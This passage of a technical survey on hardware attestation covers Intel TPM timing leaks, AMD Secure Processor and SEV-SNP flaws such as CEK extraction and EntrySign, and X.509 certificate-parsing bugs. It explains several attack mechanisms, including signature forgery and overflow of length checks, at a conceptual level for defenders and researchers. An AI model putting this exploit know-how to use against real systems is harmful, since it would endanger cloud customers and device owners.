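| Remote VPN client | Intel firmware TPM | ECDSA | 44,032 | about 5 hours |

The signature counts are more reliable than the times, though the timing errors hardly matter to a victim. Moghimi and colleagues measured about 130 milliseconds per ECDSA signature on Intel's TPM. At that speed, 15,042 signatures take about 33 minutes, not 18, and the "less than two minutes" in the abstract should be nearly three.

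As with the slot-reuse flaw of 2026, requiring administrator rights offers little protection in attestation. The ECSchnorr test used the TPM's quote command, which signs the stored measurements for a verifier. An attacker could request about a thousand attestations, recover the key that signed them, and then forge more. The remote attack targeted strongSwan, an open-source VPN server, over a wired local network, and a noisier connection would make it harder.

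The Infineon chip's signing times also varied, but the researchers found no way to use this. Nuvoton's ECDSA signatures took constant time.

Intel told the researchers in February 2019 that its firmware TPM contained an outdated version of Intel's own cryptographic library. The TPM reference code had much the same problem, except that Intel's outdated copy came from inside the company. Intel released a fix on 12 November 2019, more than nine months after the report. STMicroelectronics learned of the attack in May 2019 and supplied an updated chip, which the researchers confirmed in September resisted it.

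### What the certificates missed

The STMicroelectronics chip was certified under Common Criteria, in which an independent laboratory checks a product against published requirements. The requirements for TPMs explicitly included resistance to timing attacks. The chip was also certified under FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic products.

*TPM-FAIL* named one Common Criteria certificate for the chip. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) found more with a tool that follows references between certification documents. A search for the chip's name and firmware versions returned five certificates, and their references led to seven more. Six of the twelve listed a vulnerable firmware version. They compared version numbers and did not test the chips, but their results show that a buyer who looked only for the certificate named in *TPM-FAIL* could have missed an affected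 product.

Janovsky and colleagues found that, across the scheme, products certified to a higher assurance level tended to have less severe flaws (a correlation of −0.28), but found no significant link between that level and the number of flaws. The analysis excluded smartcards, whose makers rarely report flaws in the public database, and a correlation can't show that certification caused the difference.

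### Has hardening reduced the flaws?

Intel has changed the engine considerably since these cases. Version 15, for the Tiger Lake generation, added hardware protection against attacks that redirect a program's execution. Version 16, for Alder Lake, added Data Fortify, which compares the requested size with the size of the destination when firmware calls a standard function to copy data. This check directly defends against many overflows. Alder Lake also has circuits designed to detect disturbances of the supply voltage, the technique behind CVE-2021-0146.

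These measures are well suited to the overflows and the voltage attack, but they would not have fixed the AMT login check or the timing leak, because in both cases the code stayed within its memory and ran in the intended order.

It is harder to establish whether flaws have become rarer. Gehler and colleagues describe what each mechanism is designed to prevent but do not compare the number of flaws before and after. The number of advisories would be a poor measure because it also depends on how hard Intel looks for flaws. Intel reported in *IPAS* (2020) that it had itself found 87% of the CSME flaws it addressed in 2019, so a jump in that year's count could reflect better searching.

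Intel has also continued to inherit flaws from outside code. The TPM reference-code flaws of 2025 and 2026 both affected Intel. A size check on copied data would not catch the slot-reuse error.

Some newer Intel chips have a Partner Security Engine that can host TPM functions, including Microsoft's Pluton. Moving the TPM there could reduce what an attacker gains from a flaw in the CSME, but adds another security processor whose firmware needs auditing.

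### Which repairs last?

Intel could fix the login check, the overflows and its TPM's timing leak with new firmware, but someone with physical access may be able to reinstall the old signed firmware unless the chip's fuses record a minimum version. Several of the generations with the worst flaws do not support that safeguard.

| Generation | 2017 overflows | CVE-2019-0090 | Hardware block on old firmware |
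|---|---|---|---|
| Skylake, Kaby Lake | Affected | Affected | None |
| Apollo Lake | Affected | Affected | Only if the computer maker enabled it |
| Gemini Lake | Unaffected | Affected | Only if the computer maker enabled it |
| Cannon Lake, Coffee Lake | Unaffected | Affected | Needs support in the boot firmware |
| Comet Lake | Unaffected | Fixed in hardware | Managed by the computer maker |

On a Skylake machine, the 2017 repair protects against an attacker who works through the normal update software but not against an owner or thief with the right equipment. Intel likewise says in its white paper that the latest firmware prevents known attacks except physical rollback to the versions with the 2017 flaws.

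After TPM-FAIL, an owner who installed the new firmware also needed to create a new signing key, in case an attacker had already recovered the old one by timing the TPM. Nobody can replace the chipset key in this way, and Intel accepts that its procedure for issuing new attestation keys is no longer secure once an attacker has compromised the ROM.

The newer engines, versions 15 and 16, issue their own certificates from a key that the ROM derives, so they can replace their attestation keys after an update without contacting Intel's server. This makes it easier to recover from a firmware flaw, but it makes attestation depend even more on the ROM. If someone found a serious flaw in the ROM, a verifier's safest response would be to stop accepting that generation of chips, including the many that nobody had attacked.

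## What has gone wrong in AMD's security processor?

AMD's counterpart to Intel's Management Engine is the AMD Secure Processor, which AMD introduced in 2013 and long called the Platform Security Processor. It is an ARM processor on the same chip as the main x86 cores. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, describe how it starts a machine:

1. Boot code in the Secure Processor's ROM runs before the main cores do.
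2. It loads AMD's root public key from flash memory, hashes it and compares the hash with a value in the ROM.
3. With that key it checks the signature on the next boot stage, which also comes from flash.
4. That stage sets up the memory and the rest of the chip. The Secure Processor then loads the boot firmware for the main cores and starts them.

The Secure Processor also runs AMD's firmware TPM and, on EPYC server chips, manages Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). A cloud server runs many customers' virtual machines under a hypervisor, a program that the cloud provider controls and that can normally read all of their memory. SEV encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key that the Secure Processor keeps from the hypervisor. Before handing over any secrets, the customer asks for an attestation, which includes a hash of the virtual machine's initial memory.

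SEV is meant to protect customers from the provider, which has administrator rights on the server, so it has to withstand attacks that require those rights.

### The CTS Labs claims of 2018

On 12 March 2018 the Israeli firm CTS Labs told AMD about 13 vulnerabilities. It went public less than 24 hours later, according to AMD's statement in TechPowerUp's *Initial AMD Technical Assessment of CTS Labs Research* (2018). Vendors usually get much longer to prepare a fix, so many people were suspicious of the claims, but the flaws were real. CTS Labs had asked the security company Trail of Bits to review its work, and Trail of Bits' *"AMD Flaws" Technical Summary* (2018) confirms that the demonstration code worked as described on the hardware the company tested.

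CTS Labs sorted the flaws into groups. As Vortez reported, AMD planned Secure Processor firmware updates for three of them, called Masterkey, Ryzenfall and Fallout, while the fourth, Chimera, was in a chipset from another company. Masterkey mattered most for attestation, because it could let an attacker disable the firmware TPM or SEV. AnandTech's *Security Researchers Publish Ryzen Flaws, Gave AMD 24 hours Prior Notice* says that CTS Labs had made two of the three Masterkey variants work on EPYC and Ryzen chips and had not attempted the third. (The firmware TPM separately had an overflow in code that parses a certificate.)

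AMD confirmed the flaws, stressed that an attacker needed administrator access, and promised fixes within weeks, according to AnandTech's *AMD Confirms CTS-Labs Exploits*. CTS-Labs replied that several fixes would probably take months. Research published the following year showed that when a fix arrived mattered less than whether the chip still accepted the old firmware afterwards.

### Attestation keys that outlived the patch

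Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, studied Naples, the first generation of EPYC. They found a flaw in how the Secure Processor's operating system checked signatures on the components it loaded. The flaw let them load their own version of the SEV firmware, which could read the Secure Processor's private memory. They extracted the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK), the private key that identifies a chip as a genuine AMD product, from three EPYC chips. As proof, they signed their paper's title with an extracted key, so that anyone could check the signature against AMD's certificate.

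AMD had already corrected the firmware, but Naples chips still accepted older signed versions. Anyone who could write to the flash memory could reinstall the faulty version, and on some motherboards the normal update mechanism allowed this remotely. AMD told the researchers that it could revoke the firmware signing key by changing a fuse setting. The researchers examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found that the latest updates were signed with the same key as the vulnerable version.

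Revoking the signing key would have stopped further extractions, but it would not have invalidated any CEK that an attacker already had. The chip derives its CEK from a secret in its fuses:

CEK = KDF(chip secret)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that turns one secret into another. The firmware version is not an input to the CEK's derivation, so a chip's CEK never changes, even after a patch.

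This is why an attacker can forge an attestation for a fully patched server. Suppose a provider extracts a server's CEK while the server runs faulty firmware, then installs the corrected version. The provider can then bypass the corrected firmware by using the CEK to certify a key pair generated in ordinary software. The customer checks the certificates up to AMD's root key and finds every signature valid. The customer then sets up an encrypted channel to what appears to be the Secure Processor, and the provider's software sends the expected hash over it. Customers can require a minimum version of SEV's programming interface, but this doesn't prevent the attack because the firmware reports the version, so a forger can claim any.

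The key can also come from a different server. The provider tells the customer the chip's ID, and the customer uses it to fetch the matching certificate from AMD. A cloud customer usually has no reason to expect one particular chip, so a CEK from any genuine EPYC of that generation works. The virtual machine can then run on a computer without SEV. Buhren and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could profit by charging for SEV without using it. Providers save memory by storing identical pages from different virtual machines only once, and SEV's encryption prevents this.

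An attacker could also use a stolen CEK against a virtual machine already running on a patched, genuine server. Providers move running virtual machines between servers, for instance when hardware fails. In the first version of SEV, the source server's firmware checks the destination's certificates and then sends the encrypted memory, along with the keys to decrypt it. An attacker with any valid CEK can pose as the destination, and the source server will send them the keys even though it follows the protocol correctly. Customers can forbid migration, but then they lose much of the flexibility they pay a cloud provider for.

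The researchers gave AMD the three extracted keys so that it could revoke their certificates. AMD cannot do this for stolen keys that it does not know about. Buhren and colleagues therefore proposed including the firmware versions in the derivation:

first secret = KDF(operating system version, chip secret)

second secret = KDF(SEV firmware version, first secret)

CEK = KDF(second secret)

Only the boot ROM would have access to the chip secret. The scheme resembles DICE, with version numbers in place of hashes. AMD's later SEV-SNP, which it introduced in 2020 and offers from the third EPYC generation on, has a similar arrangement. Paradžik, Derek and Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP Software Interface*, explain that it signs reports with a key derived from the chip's secrets and a digest of its firmware version numbers. (A cloud provider can use a key of its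 own instead, which AMD also ties to a version.)

An attacker who steals a chip's version 1 key can sign only version 1 reports, which a customer who requires version 2 will reject. This works only if AMD raises a version number with each security fix and customers enforce a minimum version. As with Intel's chipset key, the protection fails if the attacker obtains the chip secret itself.

### Google's source-code review

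Buhren and colleagues had to work from AMD's compiled firmware and recordings of the chip's reads from flash memory. Google, which offers virtual machines protected by SEV, had better access. Google Cloud's *Security through collaboration* describes several months of joint work by its security team, Project Zero (Google's vulnerability research group), and AMD's firmware and product security teams. *Securing the Unseen* (Cohen and Eads, 2023) reports that the reviewers had hardware, design documents and source code. They examined the Secure Processor in Milan, the third EPYC generation (Forshaw, 2022).

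The review led AMD to fix 19 vulnerabilities, by the count in Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort*. The report, Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues' *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (2022), covers several kinds of error:

- Code that computes HMACs could read out of bounds and leak private data.
- The function that verifies RSA-PSS signatures, a common form of RSA signature, could write out of bounds.
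- The firmware reused a key for persistent storage.
- When the firmware swapped a virtual machine out of memory, it chose initialisation vectors from too small a range. These are values that should differ each time the same key encrypts something.
- A deactivated virtual machine could reveal secrets that its owner had supplied at launch.

A memory-safe language would have contained the first two errors, but the storage and encryption errors would compile in any language.

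The review was unusually thorough, but the number of flaws it found is weak evidence of how many remained, and researchers have since found more in SEV-SNP. In August 2023 AMD published the source code of the SEV-SNP firmware for Genoa, the fourth EPYC generation, so outsiders can now examine it without a private agreement.

### EntrySign: a checksum in place of a hash

In 2025 AMD and Google disclosed EntrySign (CVE-2024-56161), a flaw in how AMD processors check microcode. Microcode is a layer of instructions, which AMD can patch, that determines how the main cores execute a program. It does not run on the Secure Processor, but SEV-SNP's trusted computing base includes it because a virtual machine cannot be safe on cores that misexecute its code.

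AMD signs each microcode patch with an RSA private key. According to Desde Linux's *EntrySign also affects AMD Zen 5 processors and jeopardizes microcode verification*, the patch contains the matching public key, and the processor uses a short digest of that key to check that it is AMD's. This design is sound if nobody can find a second public key with the same digest. A good hash function ensures this, but AMD used AES-CMAC, which does not.

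AES-CMAC is a message authentication code, a keyed checksum. Two parties who share a secret key can use it to detect changes to their messages. It cuts a message into 16-byte blocks m₁ to mₙ and encrypts them in a chain:

c₁ = E(m₁)

c₂ = E(c₁ ⊕ m₂), and so on

checksum = E(cₙ₋₁ ⊕ mₙ ⊕ k′)

Here E is AES encryption under the shared key, ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and k′ is a constant derived from the key. Someone without the key cannot compute E, so they cannot predict the checksum of an altered message. But AES, unlike a hash function, is designed to be reversed by anyone who has the key. That person can choose most of a message freely, then work backwards from the desired checksum to find the block that will produce it.

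TechSpot reports that the key AMD had used since the first Zen processors was an example published in documentation from NIST, the US standards institute. A secret key would not have helped for long, because every processor needs the key to perform the check, and anyone who extracted it from one chip could have used it against every chip that shared it. HMAC would have been safe even with a published key, because it is built on a hash function. The mistake was the choice of function, which allowed an attacker to create a public key that passed as AMD's and sign microcode with the matching private key.

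AMD says that an attacker with local administrator privileges could load malicious microcode and break the confidentiality and integrity of a virtual machine running under SEV-SNP. Google's deliberately harmless demonstration made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4 but marked the number as invalid, so that correctly written software would ignore it. Google tested it on a Milan server chip and a Ryzen chip, according to the advisory archived by Openwall (2025).

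An accurate SEV-SNP attestation report could therefore still give false assurance. The report contains a measurement of the customer's virtual machine but only a version number for the microcode, so a correct measurement did not show whether the provider had changed how instructions worked on the cores running the virtual machine.

According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4*, Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, AMD had a fix by 17 December, and the two companies planned to disclose the flaw on 3 February 2025, after customers had had time to install the fix. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that the news got out early, in January, when an Asus update page mentioned the flaw by description. AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected products in April.

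The faulty check is in the processor's ROM, so AMD's fix is new microcode that prevents malicious microcode from loading afterwards. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) warns that an operating-system update alone is not a complete fix, because the check happens so early, and that owners need a BIOS update from the computer maker.

AMD also updated the SEV firmware on some platforms so that customers can see the repair in the attestation report. Customers on one affected platform should look for SEV-SNP firmware version 24 and microcode version 219, according to Google Cloud's *Security bulletins*. The signing key depends on the version numbers, so a provider that keeps the old SEV firmware cannot simply write the new number into a report. The first two EPYC generations also needed new microcode, but they do not support SEV-SNP, so their customers have no such report to check.

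### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

Paradžik and colleagues looked for flaws in the rules for using SEV-SNP, which correct code would not prevent. They modelled its software interface from AMD's specification and analysed the model with Tamarin, an automated tool for proving properties of security protocols. They checked nearly a hundred properties, 36 of them about security. Of those 36, 31 held, including every property about keeping keys secret.

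The five failures occur only when the customer allows migration. A virtual machine encrypts its messages to the Secure Processor with a key that moves with it during migration, so a message is not tied to the server where it was written. Suppose a virtual machine on outdated server A requests an attestation. The provider holds back the request, moves the virtual machine to patched server B, and delivers the request there. B signs a report with its own identity and firmware version, although the virtual machine was running on A when it sent the request.

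A malicious provider can get much the same result without withholding messages. It runs the virtual machine on A, moves it to B whenever the customer wants an attestation, and then moves it back. The customer receives genuine reports from a patched server where the virtual machine spends almost none of its time. This attack does not require a stolen key or a coding error.

Paradžik and colleagues did not try these attacks on hardware, because the open-source tools did not yet fully support SEV-SNP migration. The attacks follow from the specification, so the main uncertainty is how easily a provider could carry them out. Changing the message key after each migration would prevent the confusion between servers, but the researchers saw no way to do this without restarting the virtual machine.

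The paper recommends that the migration agent, a protected virtual machine that supervises moves, refuse to move a virtual machine between servers with different firmware versions. AMD's specification makes the agent responsible for enforcing migration policy but does not define that policy. The paper includes no response from AMD. For now, a customer who needs to know which firmware protects a virtual machine can forbid migration or insist on an agent with a strict policy.

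### Firmware flaws of 2025 and 2026

SEV-SNP relies on the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each page of memory and prevents the hypervisor from remapping a customer's pages. The Secure Processor sets up this table when SEV-SNP starts. Researchers at ETH Zurich found that the main cores, which the provider controls, could alter parts of the table during set-up. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes this flaw, CVE-2025-0033, as a race condition, an error whose result depends on which of two components acts first.

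Another attack, Fabricked, became public in 2026 and undermines attestation more directly. It targets Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. Tom's Hardware reports that a malicious host could use it to read a protected virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. The researchers said it worked every time and required neither physical access nor running code inside the victim's virtual machine. AMD released firmware updates for Zen 3 to Zen 5.

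Ordinary memory errors also continue to appear. An AMD bulletin (2026) lists CVE-2025-0031, a use-after-free in the SEV firmware, in which the firmware kept using memory it had already released. A malicious hypervisor could use this flaw to activate a migrated virtual machine on a different processor socket from its migration agent, against the customer's policy. AMD gave it a moderate severity score of 4.6 out of 10.

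### Physical access and AMD's threat model

*faulTPM* describes an attack on AMD's Secure Processor that requires no programming error. Jacob and colleagues made the processor malfunction by disturbing its supply voltage at the right moment, and extracted a secret unique to the chip. With this secret they could decrypt everything the firmware TPM had stored in flash memory, including its keys. The attack takes two to three hours with physical access to the machine. It defeats BitLocker, Microsoft's disk encryption, in its default setting, which relies on the TPM alone. If the owner has also set a PIN, the disk's security depends on how hard the PIN is to guess, because the attacker can try PINs without the TPM's limit on attempts.

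AMD excludes physical attacks from SEV-SNP's threat model. For this reason, its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* declined to offer any mitigation for an attack that requires access to the motherboard. But the cloud provider owns the building and the servers, so customers still have to trust its staff, even though they don't have to trust its hypervisor.

AMD has fixed at least one set of flaws that it considers outside its threat model. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which AMD published on 11 August 2026, concerns flaws that could allow an attacker with physical access to run code on the Secure Processor. AMD had already released fixes for its main server chips in November and December 2025 as an extra precaution.

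The bulletin links the fix to a "platform info" bit and notes that the package for Milan did not raise the bootloader's version number. On those chips, a customer who checks only the bootloader version can't tell repaired from unrepaired firmware. If no other version number changed, the repaired and unrepaired firmware would share a signing key, and an attacker who had extracted that key before the repair could forge a report with the bit set.

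## How does reading a certificate go wrong?

Before a verifier can trust a measurement, it must read the chain of X.509 certificates that came with it, which an attacker may have sent. The parser, the code that reads a certificate, can corrupt its own memory, accept a certificate or signature that it should reject, or interpret a certificate differently from another parser. AMD's firmware TPM had a memory error of this sort in 2018, and the certificate format makes such errors easy to make.

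### Tags, lengths and values

Certificates follow a notation called ASN.1 and travel as bytes in an encoding called DER. Every DER element has a tag for its type, a length and a value. A very short example, in hexadecimal, is:

30 03 02 01 05

The five bytes 30 03 02 01 05 encode a sequence holding the integer 5. Tag 30 means a sequence, and 03 is the length of its contents in bytes. The contents are another element, with tag 02 for an integer, length 01 and value 05.

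Changing the length byte from 03 to 7F gives the sequence a stated length of 127 bytes, although only three follow. A parser that does not check the stated length against the number of bytes it received will read the next 124 bytes of memory too.

This comparison is hard because elements nest many levels deep. In 30 03 02 05 05, the integer's length field is five, but the sequence around it has only one byte left. If these bytes come early in a long certificate, a check against the end of the certificate will pass because enough bytes follow. The parser has to check against the end of the sequence, so it needs a separate limit for every level.

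Lengths above 127 need more than one byte. The first byte then gives the number of length bytes that follow, plus 128, so 82 01 F4 is a length of 500. An attacker can also write 84 FF FF FF FF, a length of 4,294,967,295. Suppose a parser with 32-bit numbers is at position 100 and runs this check:

position + length ≤ end

The sum is too large for 32 bits and wraps round to 99, so the check passes. Rearranging it avoids the problem:

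length ≤ end − position

DER requires the shortest form of each length. BER, the looser set of rules it derives from, also allows a length of 3 to appear as 81 03 or 82 00 03, and some parsers accept these forms.

Many certificate fields are optional, and a parser detects that one is missing only when it reaches the tag of a later field. A missing field still has a meaning. For example, the basicConstraints extension contains a flag showing that the holder is a certificate authority (CA) and may issue certificates, so if the flag is missing, the holder may not issue them.

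The signature cannot protect the parser from any of this, because the software has to parse some of the certificate before it can check the signature. A certificate consists of a signed part, the name of the signature algorithm, and the signature, and the software has to find where the signed part ends and which algorithm to use. It also needs the issuer's public key, which is usually in another certificate from the same sender. A parser could reduce the risk by extracting only these pieces, checking the signatures from the root downwards, and then reading the rest, but general-purpose libraries usually decode the whole certificate first.

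### The overflow in AMD's firmware TPM

A TPM's endorsement certificate is the manufacturer's statement that the endorsement key belongs to a genuine TPM. AMD's firmware TPM kept this certificate in non-volatile storage and read it when a program asked for a new primary key. Cohen (2018), in *AMD PSP fTPM Remote Code Execution*, found that EkCheckCurrentCert, the function that read the certificate, copied an element of it onto the stack without checking that the element would fit.

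The stack is the memory where functions keep their working data and the address where the program should continue when each function ends. An overflow can overwrite that address and redirect the program. Cohen, a Google researcher, had no AMD hardware to test, so he ran the function in an emulator with a crafted certificate. He confirmed that the certificate's contents could determine which instruction ran next.

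Emulating the function does not demonstrate a complete attack on a real computer, but the real processor had few defences against one. As far as Cohen knew, it had no guard values to detect an overwritten stack, no rule against executing data as code, and no randomised memory layout.

Cohen deliberately looked at AMD's own code and not the TPM reference code, which already contained the length-field errors that Quarkslab described in 2023.

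The advisory's title caused some confusion about who could exploit the flaw. Firmware Security's *a bit more on AMD PSP vuln* quotes Cohen's clarification that "remote" referred to running code on the TPM and that the attacker still needed local access to the host. AMD told The Register, for *Security hole in AMD CPUs' hidden secure processor revealed ahead of patches* (2018), that the attacker had to reach the motherboard and modify its flash memory. Dino Dai Zovi of the security company Capsule8 thought that privileged access to the host would also be enough.

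By either account, the machine's owner could carry out the attack. The owner might then forge attestations, because AMD acknowledged that the attacker would gain access to what the TPM protected, including cryptographic keys.

Cohen reported the flaw on 28 September 2017, and AMD had a fix by 7 December. He published on 3 January 2018, after his 90-day deadline had passed but before computer makers had delivered the fix. AMD expected BIOS updates for a limited number of firmware versions later that month.

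### Would attestation code reach the newer flaws?

Similar flaws still turn up in the libraries that read certificates for other programs. CIRCL's *Stack buffer overflow in CMS (Auth)EnvelopedData parsing* (2026) describes CVE-2025-15467 in OpenSSL. CMS is a format for signed and encrypted messages, such as secure email. OpenSSL copied the initialisation vector of an encrypted message into a fixed-size buffer on the stack without checking the vector's length. It did this before any authentication, so an attacker needed no key.

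OpenSSL's developers published a fix on 27 January 2026. Two weeks later Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that a second type of encrypted message reached the same code, according to Openwall. Checking a certificate chain does not use this code, so a verifier would be at risk only if it also opened encrypted CMS messages from outsiders.

CVE-2025-13151 concerns libtasn1, a library for reading ASN.1 data. One of its functions joined two names with a dot and added the zero byte that ends a string in C. Each name could have 64 characters:

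64 + 1 + 64 + 1 = 130 bytes

In libtasn1's *CVE-2025-13151*, two names can overflow a 129-byte buffer. Both names come from definitions a programmer supplies to the library, and a certificate cannot influence them. The maintainers rated the severity low and asked whether anyone knew a realistic way for an attacker to trigger the flaw. Attestation code is therefore very unlikely to reach it.

An attacker could much more easily reach CVE-2026-12340 in wolfSSL, a library for small devices. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-12340* explains that wolfSSL read the last 65 bytes of a certificate's public key without checking that the key was that long. A device could send a certificate with a shorter key and crash the program checking it. The flaw affects only builds that support SM2, a Chinese signature standard. SPDM allows SM2 signatures, so a Requester for the Chinese market could well use such a build.

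The libtasn1 and wolfSSL flaws both have a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, so an operator who ranked repairs by score alone would treat them as equally urgent. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-13151* (2026), the US agency CISA supplied the libtasn1 score and marked the flaw as exploitable over a network.

### Chains and signatures that should have failed

A parser with no memory errors can still accept a forged certificate. In a valid chain, every certificate that signs another must belong to a CA, and every signature must be correct. Vulners' *CVE-2026-5501* describes a 2026 flaw in a wolfSSL function that imitates OpenSSL's interface. If an attacker supplied an intermediate certificate that a trusted root had signed but that was not allowed to issue others, the function accepted the chain without checking the signature on the final certificate.

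This would be serious in attestation, because millions of people own a chip with a genuine certificate. If a verifier relied on this function, the owner of one such chip might be able to pass off a key generated in ordinary software as one from a second genuine chip.

In CVE-2020-0601, Windows accepted forged elliptic-curve certificates because of an optional field. An elliptic-curve public key Q comes from a private key d and a fixed starting point G:

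Q = d·G

A certificate can spell out its own curve settings, including the generator point G, instead of naming a standard curve. Windows recognised a trusted root by its public key Q and did not check that the certificate used the same G. Working out the private key d from Q and the standard G is infeasible, but an attacker who can choose G can pick d first and calculate a G that gives the right Q. Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2020, after the US National Security Agency reported it. Until then, a verifier that used Windows' own certificate checks might have accepted a forged manufacturer root.

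RSA signatures have had a similar problem with padding. Raising a signature s to the public exponent e, modulo n, should produce a block with a fixed layout:

sᵉ mod n = 00 01 FF … FF 00 ‖ algorithm and hash

For a 2,048-bit key and the SHA-256 hash function, the block has 256 bytes. 202 of them are FF, and the last 51 hold the algorithm and hash. In 2006 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher pointed out that some programs read this block from the left and stopped once they found the hash, without checking that nothing followed it.

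With e = 3, that leniency lets an attacker forge a signature without the private key. If the cube of s is smaller than n, the modulo step has no effect, and the attacker only needs an integer whose cube starts with the right bytes. Cubes are too far apart to match all 256 bytes, but an attacker can match roughly the first third and leave the rest as rubbish.

In 2014 researchers found a variant called BERserk in Mozilla's NSS library. NSS checked for leftover bytes, but it accepted overlong BER lengths inside the block, where an attacker could hide garbage bytes. A safer method is to construct the expected block and compare all 256 bytes, which requires no parsing. Keys with the exponent 65,537, now the usual choice, also resist this forgery.

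Sometimes the signature is genuine but uses an algorithm that the operator meant to forbid. Mbed TLS's *Signature algorithm restrictions not enforced on certificate chain (CVE-2026-54441)* describes this flaw in that library, which is also for embedded devices. The library's setting for permitted algorithms did not apply to signatures in the certificate chain. An application that had not also configured a separate certificate profile could accept a chain signed with an outdated algorithm.

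### One certificate, two readings

Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014) tested for such errors on a large scale in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. They collected real certificates from the internet and randomly recombined their fields to produce more than eight million "frankencerts", then gave each one to several libraries. If one library accepted a certificate and another rejected it, at least one was probably wrong, so the researchers did not need to work out in advance whether each certificate was valid.

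The test revealed 208 distinct discrepancies. Some were harmless differences in strictness, but others were serious. For example, GnuTLS and MatrixSSL let the holder of a version 1 certificate act as a CA, even though this old type has no extensions and therefore no CA flag. The libraries tested also included PolarSSL and CyaSSL, now called Mbed TLS and wolfSSL.

Later researchers chose their test inputs more carefully. *NEZHA* (Petsios, Tang and colleagues, 2017) kept the inputs that made the programs behave differently and built new ones from them. It found more than fifty times as many discrepancies as random frankencerts did. *SymCerts* (Chau, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2017) analysed which field values each program would accept, and found 48 departures from the standard in nine versions of small libraries of the kind used in firmware. Comparing libraries can't reveal a mistake they all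 share, which is one attraction of a formally verified parser.

A disagreement between programs about how to read a certificate can be dangerous even when each program works as its developers expect. Mbed TLS's *X.509 CA bit forgery via invalid basicConstraints extension (CVE-2026-49300)* (2026) describes an example from July 2026 that involves two errors in reading the CA flag.

The first is a nesting error. The extension's value is a sequence inside a container, and Mbed TLS did not check that both ended at the same point. If the sequence was cut short, Mbed TLS kept reading into the following bytes of the certificate and could find a CA flag there. Many other parsers ignored the malformed extension and treated the holder as an ordinary user or device.

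The second error involves the same kind of bytes as the example above. A basicConstraints extension may hold a true-or-false CA flag, followed by an integer that limits the length of the chain. In an extension with the value 30 03 02 01 05, the flag is missing and the limit is 5, so the holder is not a CA. For historical reasons, Mbed TLS also accepted an integer as the flag, so it read the 5 as "true".

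The advisory gives the example of a device that lets users install certificates after a separate program has approved them. Ordinary users may install a certificate for one name, and only administrators may install a CA. A malicious user submits a certificate that the approving program reads as ordinary and the device reads as a CA. The user can then log in to the device under any name. The attack fails if the program and the device both use Mbed TLS to read the certificate, because they then read it the same way. It also fails if the device accepts only certificates from a trusted CA, because a CA must not issue such certificates.

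### What device certificates add

DICE makes certificate chains long. Below the manufacturer's certificates, a Caliptra chip has one for its factory identity, one for its owner's identity, one for the first updatable firmware and one for the main firmware. The chip itself acts as a CA for most of this chain, so the CA flag is important. Without it, an attacker who had taken over the main firmware could issue a certificate for a further stage that doesn't exist.

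The Trusted Computing Group defines a measurement extension for these certificates, which holds the hash and security version of each stage's firmware. Nearly all of its fields are optional. (SPDM adds its own optional field for the device's identity.) A general-purpose library does not parse the measurement extension and returns its contents as raw bytes, so the verifier's programmers have to write or find a second DER parser for it. If they don't, the library may still accept the chain even though nothing has checked the firmware version.

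A certificate's validity dates can also be hard to check, because a chip that is just starting often has no clock, and a server's administrator can usually change the server's clock. RFC 5280, the internet standard for X.509 certificates, reserves the last second of the year 9999 for certificates with no planned expiry, which suits a key fixed in a chip. Such a certificate never expires, so a verifier has to learn about stolen keys in another way, such as from a revocation list.

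Both the device and the verifier may need a certificate parser. A device mostly sends its own certificates, but it has to read one if it also authenticates the Requester or lets an owner install a new chain. A parser bug on the device is in firmware, which is slower to update and often has weaker defences. Boot firmware and a remote verifier can also reach different results for the same chain if they check it with different libraries, as in the Mbed TLS case.

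### What libspdm inherits

DMTF's *libspdm* relies on an external library for its cryptography. It supplies adapters for Mbed TLS and OpenSSL, and wolfSSL supports libspdm 3.7.0, so a vendor can choose any of the three. In June 2026 libspdm listed Mbed TLS 3.6.5 and OpenSSL 3.5.5, though vendors can substitute other versions.

Both releases lacked later security fixes. The OpenSSL release contained the CMS repair but not the fixes that OpenSSL (2026) announced on 9 June, including one for memory misuse when checking signed messages. CIRCL's *NULL Dereference in Certificate Verification with OCSP Checking* (2026) describes another flaw disclosed that day, a crash in the certificate check. The crash occurs only if the software accepts partial chains and requires an online revocation check for every certificate, which boot firmware is unlikely to do.

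Mbed TLS 3.6.5 has more certificate-related flaws. Mageia's *Updated mbedtls packages fix security vulnerabilities* lists a one-byte over-read that a malformed elliptic-curve public key can trigger. Every elliptic-curve device certificate contains a public key of this type. Mbed TLS's *Null pointer dereference when setting a distinguished name (CVE-2026-34874)* (2026) describes a flaw in writing names into certificate requests. An SPDM Requester can ask a device to generate a certificate request, but to trigger the flaw an attacker must also make the device run out of memory at the right moment.

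| Flaw | In the version libspdm listed? | Can a device's certificate trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mbed TLS, CA flag (CVE-2026-49300) | Yes | Yes, but a forgery needs a malformed certificate that the verifier already trusts or a CA has signed |
| Mbed TLS, elliptic-curve key (CVE-2026-50583) | Probably | Probably |
| Mbed TLS, permitted algorithms (CVE-2026-54441) | Yes | No, the setting is for TLS connections |
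| Mbed TLS, certificate requests (CVE-2026-34874) | Yes | No, the flaw is in writing requests |
| OpenSSL, encrypted messages (CVE-2025-15467) | No, fixed | No |
| OpenSSL, signed messages (CVE-2026-45447) | Yes | No |
| wolfSSL, short SM2 key (CVE-2026-12340) | Depends on the vendor's copy | Yes, in builds with SM2 |

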